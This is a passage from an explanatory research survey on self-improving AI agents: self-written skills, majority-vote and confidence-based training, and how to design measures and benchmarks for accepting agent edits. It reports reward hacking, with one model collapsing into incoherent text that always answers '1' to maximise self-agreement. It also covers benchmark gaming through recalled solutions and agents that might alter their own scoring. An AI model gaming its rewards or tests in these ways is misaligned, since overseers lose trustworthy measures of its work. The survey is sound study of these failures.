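This evidence is weaker than that of Huang and colleagues in one important way, because each skill was tested on the task that had produced it. One skill for a simulated cruise control included the exact file format that the test script required. Such a skill may help by teaching a method or by supplying the answer, and the score doesn't show which. When another agent, Hermes, used MUSE's skills, its score rose from 37.24% to 51.90%, so the skills didn't depend on the agent that wrote them, but Hermes was attempting the same tasks. On a second benchmark, MUSE's own skills raised its score from 43% to 48%, only five more successes in 100 single attempts.

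Lessons from experience don't always produce a measurable gain. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent tried to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with only its tools, and in 37 of 45 when it was given lessons distilled from earlier debugging sessions. That difference is too small to show whether the lessons helped, and a study of this size would easily miss an average gain as large as the one Huang and colleagues found.

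In one challenge, which required measuring how long a program took to respond, an old lesson seems to have misled the agent. The agent succeeded in two of three attempts with a set of human-written attack templates, but in only one of three when it also had the distilled lessons. The lessons had pushed it towards symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths and doesn't suit attacks based on timing. Three attempts per condition are far too few to establish the effect, but the case shows how a conclusion from a few earlier runs can carry over to a problem where it doesn't apply.

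Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills add little when an agent's tools give it fast and exact feedback, because the agent can find and correct its mistakes as it works. Another possible explanation for their result is that the agent already succeeded in 78% of runs without lessons, which left little room for improvement.

### What separates the cases

Skills that Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote for itself lowered its pass rate by 11.3 points in SkillsBench but raised its score by 2.7 points in the MUSE experiment, which took its tasks from the same benchmark. In SkillsBench, the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task, and the audit suggests that it often ignored them in the next session. In the MUSE experiment, it wrote skills only for tasks where it already had a usable attempt. The scoring also differed, since the MUSE experiment allowed partial credit.

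The context files fit the same pattern, since the models that wrote them had read the code but hadn't seen how any attempt at a task turned out. Feedback from real attempts therefore looks important, although no experiment here varied only that feedback. The separate effect of testing and revision is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues' extractors didn't test their skills before use, and most of the skills still helped. MUSE gained more than Codex or Claude Code, but it also handled memory and long conversations differently, so its tests may not be the reason.

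Reading a skill is a poor substitute for testing it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same model and type of task, and asked which would work better. Over 151 pairs, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, about the same as chance. When the true difference was at least 5 points, it chose correctly only 15.8% of the time, so it usually picked the worse skill. An agent that approves its own edits by reading them may therefore prefer the harmful ones.

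In one such pair, written for spreadsheet tasks, the better skill warned that some programs don't calculate formulas and told the agent to write in the finished values. The worse skill gave general advice, such as to "resolve the contract before coding". Huang and colleagues compared many pairs like this and found that the skills with better results tended to explain how failures happen, give specific instructions and list risky actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged the pairs by these three features, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is probably too high, because the features came from skill pairs in the same experiment.

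In a more convincing test, the researchers gave extractors the three features, which had come from measured performance, as guidance for writing new skills. Results improved in all nine combinations tried, by an average of 1.55 points. A model had also suggested a list of criteria without looking at any results, including clarity, completeness and tone. That list also sounded reasonable, but using it lowered results by an average of 0.59 points.

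### Repeated rewriting

Most of these experiments measured a single round of writing, but a self-modifying agent may revise the same text many times. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a failure called context collapse, which appears only with repeated rewriting. An agent kept notes while working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and a model rewrote all of the notes after each step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

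This single example doesn't show how often such collapses happen. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding and editing individual entries instead of rewriting everything at once, so that one bad revision can't erase the rest.

Keeping everything has drawbacks too, however. In SkillsBench, curated skills added 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three of them, but only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained just 0.7 points. The groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, but the figures give little support to the idea that agents can safely keep adding instructions. MUSE merges overlapping skills and removes those that keep failing or go unused, which requires some record of how each one performs.

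## What happens when the agent's own confidence is the measure

GPT-5.4 did no better than chance when it judged skills by reading them. A model can also judge its own work by its confidence. One measure of confidence is the share of answers that agree when the model answers the same question many times. Another is the probability it gives to each token it writes. Researchers have used both as training rewards because neither requires knowing the right answer. In the update formula, the feedback r then comes from the model itself, and the model's weights are the part of θ that changes.

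### One round of training

Majority-vote training needs questions with a short final answer, such as maths problems. The model writes perhaps 32 solutions to one problem. A program collects the final answers and takes the most common one as the label, whether or not it is right. Each solution that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In the next round, the updated model writes the solutions, and their final answers determine the label.

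Certainty rewards score each solution without a vote, using how concentrated the model's predictions were as it wrote. A model that assigns one token a probability of 0.99 counts as more certain than one that spreads probability across several.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.40, the right answer B with 0.35 and the wrong answer C with 0.25. A is the commonest, so it becomes the label. Let each round multiply the weight of A by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and then rescale all three so that they add up to 1. After t rounds, the probability of A is

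0.40e^(0.5t) / (0.40e^(0.5t) + 0.60).

| Rounds | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% | 5% |

The average reward is the share of solutions that match the label, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 35% to 6%. The ratio of B to C stays at seven to five because the process does not favour right answers over wrong ones.

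If A is the right answer, the same arithmetic raises accuracy from 40% to 89%. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them the right answer leads with 0.40, and on the other 40 it trails with 0.35, as in the table. Average accuracy rises from 38% to 56% after five rounds, even though the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to those 40 questions. Average accuracy can never pass 60%, the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start.

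He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of multiplication from the standard training objective in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Their factor is e^(1/β), where β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. A real update makes only part of this change. They prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. But a narrow early lead may not hold. With 32 solutions, B would get more votes than A in about a third of first rounds, so chance can decide which answer training reinforces.

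### Early gains, then collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in maths. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 solutions to each. The researchers trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH benchmark, 919 from past years of the AIME competition, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a website for competition training. They measured accuracy on newer AIME problems and on problems from another competition, AMC.

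Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's, whichever set the copy had trained on. With MATH and AIME, it matched the best results of training on true answers. With DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar rate at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly three quarters of the final accuracy that true answers produced.

Accuracy then fell sharply, while accuracy under training on true answers kept improving. At the same time, the model's self-assigned reward jumped and its outputs abruptly diverged from the original model's. After 1,200 updates, it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1, which earns a perfect reward because all 32 solutions agree. The copy trained on MATH also collapsed once training went beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed too when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on DAPO.

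The example with A, B and C treats each question separately, so it predicts that accuracy should level off once the leading answers have taken over, rather than collapse. But a real model uses one set of weights for every question, and giving every question the same answer can be an easier way to make its answers agree than solving the questions. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what it was meant to represent.

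Accuracy can level off when there are few questions. In one experiment, Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without their answers. For nearly every problem, the model settled on one answer and gave it every time, but its accuracy didn't collapse. The researchers think the reward stopped providing a signal once the solutions to each problem agreed.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) saw a similar plateau in *From the Inside Out* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B by majority vote on the same competition. Agreement rose much faster than it did in training on true answers, and accuracy levelled off at about update 125. Across three benchmarks, majority-vote training raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 51.6%, compared with 78.7% for training on true answers. The 78.7% is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because that model had trained on the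 test answers.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems. All five eventually failed, and the model's outputs went wrong in three different ways.

When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the solutions became too short. That probability is the product of the individual token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give less than 0.0001. Two other rewards averaged the model's uncertainty over all the tokens in a solution, so shorter solutions no longer had an advantage. The model then padded its solutions with repeated text, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has started to repeat.

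Majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards predictions that are far from an even spread over all possible tokens, declined more gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues also varied the training settings and combined the most stable ones, but collapse still came at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes.

The number of problems mattered more. Over 600 updates, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model may memorise an answer to each one without much change in how it handles others. After training on 32 problems, its outputs differed from the original model's only about half as much as they did after training on 512.

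To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

The researchers also chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on other benchmarks. This result is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that becoming more decisive, even by training on problems the model gets wrong, helps on any problem where its confidence is well placed. They also discuss an earlier proposal that the first gains come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Under either explanation, an early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the labels were right.

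### Some models benefit more than others

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and their results don't carry over reliably to other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models, with 1,024 training problems. Majority voting lastingly improved only the maths-specialised Qwen model, on maths and science problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

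Rahman and colleagues connect these differences to what a model learned earlier, and especially to whether its written reasoning supports its final answers. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed under majority voting, by first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced clear gains, but it did not when the same problems came with only their final solutions. However, the researchers had kept only worked examples that reached the correct answer, so the training had already used outside knowledge of what was right before the model began to judge itself.

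In another test, they replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while the Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines the effects of many problems on the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on whether it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels. A hundred pushes of size 1 add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 if they all point the same way.

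To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated two updates from the same batch of solutions, one rewarding agreement with the majority and one rewarding true answers. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correcting for noise from the limited number of problems, they found a cosine within error of 1 for all five models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families.

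They then corrupted the true labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the update's direction unchanged, with an estimated cosine of 1.011 with the true update (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). They also flipped 20% by a rule that favoured short solutions, marking the longest correct ones as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This reduced the cosine to 0.287. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the true one.

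Certainty rewards have a milder form of this problem, because they favour confident writing on every question. One such reward, corrected for length, had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. This may be one reason self-certainty did worse than majority voting in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues.

The argument explains how a wrong majority can become right, which the A, B and C example cannot. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on problems outside the training set. Among 66 hard problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a right majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as they would expect from chance variation between samples. What the model learned from the training problems must have helped.

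Training on true answers still produced a better model. The majority of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 test problems before training, 77.2% after 20 updates of vote-based training, and 84.5% after 20 updates with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive updates had a small shared direction, so they built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their analysis stops at 20 updates, so it doesn't cover the long runs in which other models collapsed. However, each of their updates used 16 times as many problems as an update in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues.

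The two sets of findings may be compatible. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when many problems share the same error, and a model that is starting to answer 1 to every problem makes that kind of error. Nobody has yet measured whether errors become shared across problems just before a collapse.

### Keeping other answers available

Designers can also try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how large that reward must be. The paper uses "exploration" for any part of the training that keeps a model's answers spread out. It begins with a simplified case with a single question.

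One version rewards agreement but also pulls the probabilities towards an even spread, with strength c. The state in which all n answers are equally likely is stable only if c is above 1/n, and a state in which one answer dominates is stable only if c is below n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, these limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. Below 0.10 one answer always takes over, above 0.28 none does, and in between the outcome depends on where the model starts.

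For majority voting, Hwang and Hwang consider a bonus for rare answers. An answer that makes up a share s of the samples gets an extra reward of −c·ln(s). If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets 1 + c·ln(8/7), and the eighth gets c·ln(8). The dissenting answer gets the higher reward only if c·ln(7) > 1, so c must be greater than about 0.51.

It also matters when the bonus is added. A common training method divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the samples agree. This division enlarges the reward for agreement, so a bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large to have the same effect.

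Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 updates on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them at the start. Without a bonus, nearly all samples ended up giving the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked for collapse. With a bonus of c = 0.6, added before the division, this happened on at most 1.9% of them.

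| | Before training | Votes only | Votes with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| A separate model's choice from 32 answers is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept right answers among the model's samples. With it, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But training with the bonus hardly improved the accuracy of a single answer. Without the bonus, single-answer accuracy reached 48.1%, close to the 50% of problems on which the most common answer was right before training, roughly as expected from the 100-question example. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 answers, the untrained model did better than either trained version.

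Like the vote, the bonus doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their single-question model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is ahead. In the example with A, B and C, a large enough bonus would keep B among the samples, but A would stay ahead.

### What confidence cannot show

A model's agreement with itself can increase both while it is learning and while its performance is collapsing. In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy on new problems collapsed, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going better than ever. This confident drift suggests that a model's own confidence can serve as a training reward for a time but can't show when to stop training.

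A small number of known answers can be enough to decide when to stop training. Shafayat et al. set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to choose the stopping point. The version they chose also performed close to the model's best on all the other test sets. He et al. propose using the point of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. They describe this method as needing no labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would give, so applying the definition as written requires those answers.

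An operator without any true answers can still keep the labels from changing along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem once, then trained on those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer increase its reward by changing how it voted, which resembles an agent grading a rewrite of its instructions by the old instructions. But fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes, and Wilson and colleagues found that they provided much less useful training signal than fresh votes, despite being nearly as accurate.

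Self-judgement is more likely to work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the expression was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as training began to favour wrong expressions that the model judged correct. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

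The check worked less well for a model that was poor at following instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained to follow instructions, improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two wordings of the checking prompt, while its base version succeeded with only one. A few lines of code could check these expressions without error, so the experiment gives little evidence about tasks for which no such program exists.

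## What makes a measure of agent behaviour usable

A few lines of code can check a Countdown expression, but most agents do work that is harder to check. Suppose a company's agent answers customers and can issue refunds. On comparable cases, version A resolves 70% and issues wrongful refunds in 0.5%. The agent then edits its own instructions to produce version B, which resolves 76% and issues wrongful refunds in 2%. An acceptance rule based only on resolution rate selects B, but adding a 1% cap on wrongful refunds changes the choice to A.

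Out of 1,000 cases, version B resolves 60 more than version A and issues 15 more wrongful refunds. Whether B is better depends on what the company wants, and the agent's later edits will build on whichever version the rule selects.

### Six requirements

A measure must first track the purpose of the work. A company may want its support agent to solve customers' problems, but its software may mark a case as resolved when the customer stops writing. The agent could then improve its score by sending answers so long that customers give up. A measure may also work well at first and become misleading later, because each round of selection favours any change that raises the score, including changes that do nothing for customers.

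The agent must also be unable to alter the measure, the test cases or the records behind them. This protects against accidents as well as tampering, since an agent that tidies up its logging code might change how the company counts refunds. The framework in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lets a coding agent change its tools and code, but before every round the framework restores a set of fixed rules from its own copy. The agent can use a practice scorer in its workspace, while the framework gives each saved version a separate held-out score.

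A usable measure can detect the changes that matter. If the company's test cases include no refund requests, adding more of the same cases won't reveal the difference between A and B. Even in 200 suitable cases, A would make only about one wrongful refund and B about four, too few to compare them confidently. A test also can't distinguish between versions if it is so easy that they all pass or so hard that they all fail.

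A measure has to include anything that must not get worse. The resolution rate leaves out refunds, so an acceptance rule based on it can't reject B for issuing too many. Each SWE-bench task has one set of tests that fail until the agent fixes the fault and another that passed before the change and must still pass afterwards. The second set can catch regressions, but only in behaviour that someone thought to test.

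Scores from different months must be comparable. If the company replaces its test cases in June, a fall from 70% to 65% may mean only that the new cases are harder. Replacing the model that grades the answers can also change the score, even if the grading instructions stay the same.

Finally, the company has to be able to run the measure on every change. If a full test takes a week, people will be tempted to skip it for edits that look harmless, and those edits may add up to drift. Testing on fewer cases takes less time but makes small changes in behaviour harder to detect.

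Predicting which edits are worth testing can save money. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) built a linear predictor that used the parent agent's success rate and eight features of the proposed code change. In twelve runs with GPT-4o, the selected agents solved 87.0% of held-out programming problems, compared with 84.2% when the predictor used only the parent's success rate. Training the predictor required testing 96 edits four times each on 16 problems, or about 6,100 attempts. The predictor only helps choose which edits to test, so the search still evaluates an agent before returning it.

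### Where the measurements come from

Automatic tests are the easiest to repeat. The company could replay old cases with known correct outcomes and check whether the agent refunds only eligible customers. It could run the same tests on A and B before any customer uses the new version. But a program can't easily check whether an explanation was clear, and old cases may not include the problems customers have now.

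A language model can judge such qualities with a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a loop in which a model grades reviews written by an agent and turns the failed criteria into feedback for another model, which revises the agent's skill. When a different model graded fresh reviews, the average score was 0.58 with the original, vague skill, 0.74 with the revised one and 0.78 with one curated by experts. Using a second grader makes it less likely that the revision merely fit the first grader's biases, but both graders were language models.

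Judges can also disagree widely about the same kind of work. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had four automated reviewers assess scientific papers written by one AI system. One accepted 1% of the papers and another accepted 64%. Switching between judges this different would greatly change an agent's score even if the agent stayed the same.

User ratings can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a test or rubric. But they come only from people who choose to respond, who may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Ratings also measure satisfaction, which may conflict with what the company wants. For example, a customer who receives a refund they weren't owed has good reason to give version B five stars.

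Operational outcomes, such as the number of reopened cases or the total cost of refunds, are often the measures closest to the agent's purpose. But they take time to appear and depend on much besides the agent. For example, a faulty product may increase refunds in the same week that the company installs a new version of the agent. Randomly assigning customers to A or B removes most of this problem, but it exposes real customers to B before the company knows whether B is safe. Every 1,000 customers assigned to B would lead to about 20 wrongful refunds.

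These sources can be checked against one another. The company might use automatic tests to reject bad candidates with little effort, a judge to assess the wording of answers, and a small trial to find out whether better test results lead to fewer reopened cases. If they don't, the tests probably don't measure how well the agent serves its purpose.

### When tests reject correct work

An automatic test can fail correct work every time it runs, because people write the tests, even though its verdicts don't depend on taste as those of judges or raters can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers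 reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to show Python's type hints in software diagrams. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution would fail if its author had named the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, the description of one task in the mathematics library SymPy included only one of the three faults that its tests covered.

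The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks selected for the audit, which didn't cover the rest of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. An agent that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84% because of those 82 tasks alone. The best published score was 80.9% when the audit appeared, so the tests may have contributed as much as the models to the slow progress near the top.

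An agent may meet the hidden requirements because its model's training data included the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some original solutions or task descriptions.

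OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In a closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken. Software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. They found that some tests were too strict and others were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

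The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could account for at most 66 to 73 points of that score, so at least 8 to 14 points came from broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, gives a lower estimate, that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

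These flaws do less harm when the only aim is comparing two versions of an agent. A broken task that neither version can pass wastes an attempt, but it lowers both scores equally and so doesn't change the difference between them. The danger is that a self-modifying agent may make an edit that helps only with the broken tasks. For example, it might add an instruction to recall how the original project fixed the fault. This could raise its SWE-bench score, and the acceptance rule would then keep the instruction, even though it would be useless on a company's private code.

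### Putting several measures into one number

A measure may need to cover cost and time as well as success. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests coding agents on improvements such as better coding style, found that running time and token use varied by orders of magnitude between agents. More spending didn't consistently produce better results, so an operator can't judge quality by cost.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, combined the three in one formula. Their agent, SICA, edits its own Python code, and the version with the highest utility so far makes the next edit. Utility is

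U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per problem. The min terms stop the penalties from growing once a problem has cost $10 or taken 300 seconds. The system cancels any attempt that reaches the time limit and halves its utility, so work done by then still gets partial credit.

The weights make one percentage point of score worth 0.005, the same as saving 20 cents or six seconds per problem. A version that scores five percentage points lower therefore gets the same total if it is 30 seconds faster per problem. The formula would also give 0.5 both to an agent that gave up immediately at no cost and to one that solved every problem for $10 each and finished just before the time limit.

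The search didn't drift towards giving up. SICA's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, and the 15 rounds of editing cost about $7,000. But the weights could still affect which version scored highest. If the four benchmarks for which the paper gives average results count equally and timeouts are ignored, the agent from round 14 has a utility of about 0.66, while the agent from round 12 has 0.67. The round 12 agent solved only 44% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53% for the round 14 agent, but it was cheaper and faster. By the same calculation, the starting agent had a utility of about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 for giving up.

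The support company could use a weighted sum too, but it would have to decide how many resolved cases make up for one wrongful refund. B resolves 60 more cases and issues 15 more wrongful refunds, so B wins if that number is less than four, and A wins if it is more. There may be no good reason to choose three rather than five.

A cap avoids that choice, but it creates a sharp boundary. A version with 1.1% wrongful refunds ranks below one with 0.9%, however many more cases it resolves. The cap also gives the agent no credit for reducing wrongful refunds from 0.9% to 0.1%. A cap suits harms that the company won't accept in exchange for better service, while a weighted sum suits drawbacks that it would accept, such as a few seconds of waiting.

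### A good score and a good ancestor

A company choosing which version to run needs to know how well each one works now. A search that will continue for many rounds also needs a way to choose which version to modify next, and the highest scorer may not be the best choice. Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions that perform better are also better at modifying themselves, on the grounds that self-modification is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this link, since people wrote the step that decides what to change and the agent can't improve it. The system in *Hyperagents* lets the agent edit that step as well.

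Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute that present scores predict later progress. For instance, one edit might add a trick that solves two more tasks but doesn't help with later improvements, while another might solve nothing new but reorganize the code so that the next ten edits are easier. A search that always favours the higher score would build on the first edit.

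Wang and colleagues instead value an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define clade metaproductivity as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′), for all a′ in the clade of a].

Here a is the agent, E is the expected value over the ways the rest of the search might go, and U is an agent's average success on the tasks. CMP is the expected score of the best member of the clade when the search ends. This assumes that the search can identify the best member; if it can't, U applies to whichever member it would select.

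Nobody can observe that future, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP = successes in the clade / all attempts in the clade.

Suppose agent P has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children have solved 8 and 7 of 20. Agent Q has solved only 9 of 20, but its children have solved 12 and 13. P has the better score, 60% against 45%. But P's clade (P and its descendants) has 27 successes in 60 attempts, or 45%, while Q's has 34, or 57%. The system is therefore more likely to modify Q next. This clade score is an average, whereas CMP is about the best descendant. The system reduces the mismatch by testing strong agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the average.

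To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues found the best score among each agent's descendants in completed searches, and calculated how closely each system's ratings of agents correlated with that score. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate, because that branch includes the score being predicted.

| Rating | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
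|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship. The weighted figures count ratings more heavily when they are based on more test results. The clade estimate did best in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench was small when all agents counted equally, at 0.512 against 0.444. There is therefore stronger evidence that present scores predict poorly than that clade estimates predict well.

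All three systems also started from the same agent, with a limit of 800 task attempts each. That agent solved 40.0% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 20.3% of the Polyglot tasks.

| System | SWE-bench | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

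The SWE-bench scores correspond to 30, 32 and 34 of the 60 tasks, so each system differs from the next by only two tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. The time savings are much larger than the differences in score, but they come partly from running edits and tests in parallel, which another system could do without using clades.

A longer run gives better evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds general improvements. After 8,000 attempts on the full SWE-bench Verified, the success rate had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that weren't in SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the resulting agent.

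Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce a Gödel Machine's decisions. Two of the assumptions are that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's quality matters. The second is reasonable for a search that runs in isolation, but a company's customers deal with whichever version is in use that day. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses clades only to choose which agent to modify. It chooses which agent to return based on each agent's own test results. The company could likewise keep version B as a starting point for further edits while the cap on refunds keeps it away from customers.

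### Fixed measures and changing ones

All of these searches compare agents by a fixed measure, so a score of 50% means the same thing in the first round and the eightieth. But a fixed measure saturates, meaning it stops separating good versions from better ones. When Iacob and colleagues ran long searches with a fixed evaluation, progress stalled once the candidates were strong enough to look about the same. They conclude that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. That is a little too strong, because an agent can improve at things the test omits, although selection by that test won't favour those improvements.

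Their alternative, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the evaluation during the search. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. The system develops agents that do tasks, such as writing scientific papers, alongside agents that evaluate the results. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and divides the run into epochs.

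During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every paper. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor is a set of papers already known to have been accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor, where the score is a cautious estimate that allows for the limited number of examples.

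The anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting with the agents they grade. If approval from the writers' current evaluator were enough, the system could end up with an evaluator that approved everything. But the comparison on the anchor has a margin of error. Iacob and colleagues show that if every evaluator's estimated score is within η of its true score, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one. With an error of up to 3 points, a replacement could lower accuracy on the anchor by as much as 6 points.

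After an evaluator is replaced, the system erases every score that depended on it. Otherwise, the system would rank agents by a mixture of two standards. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders.

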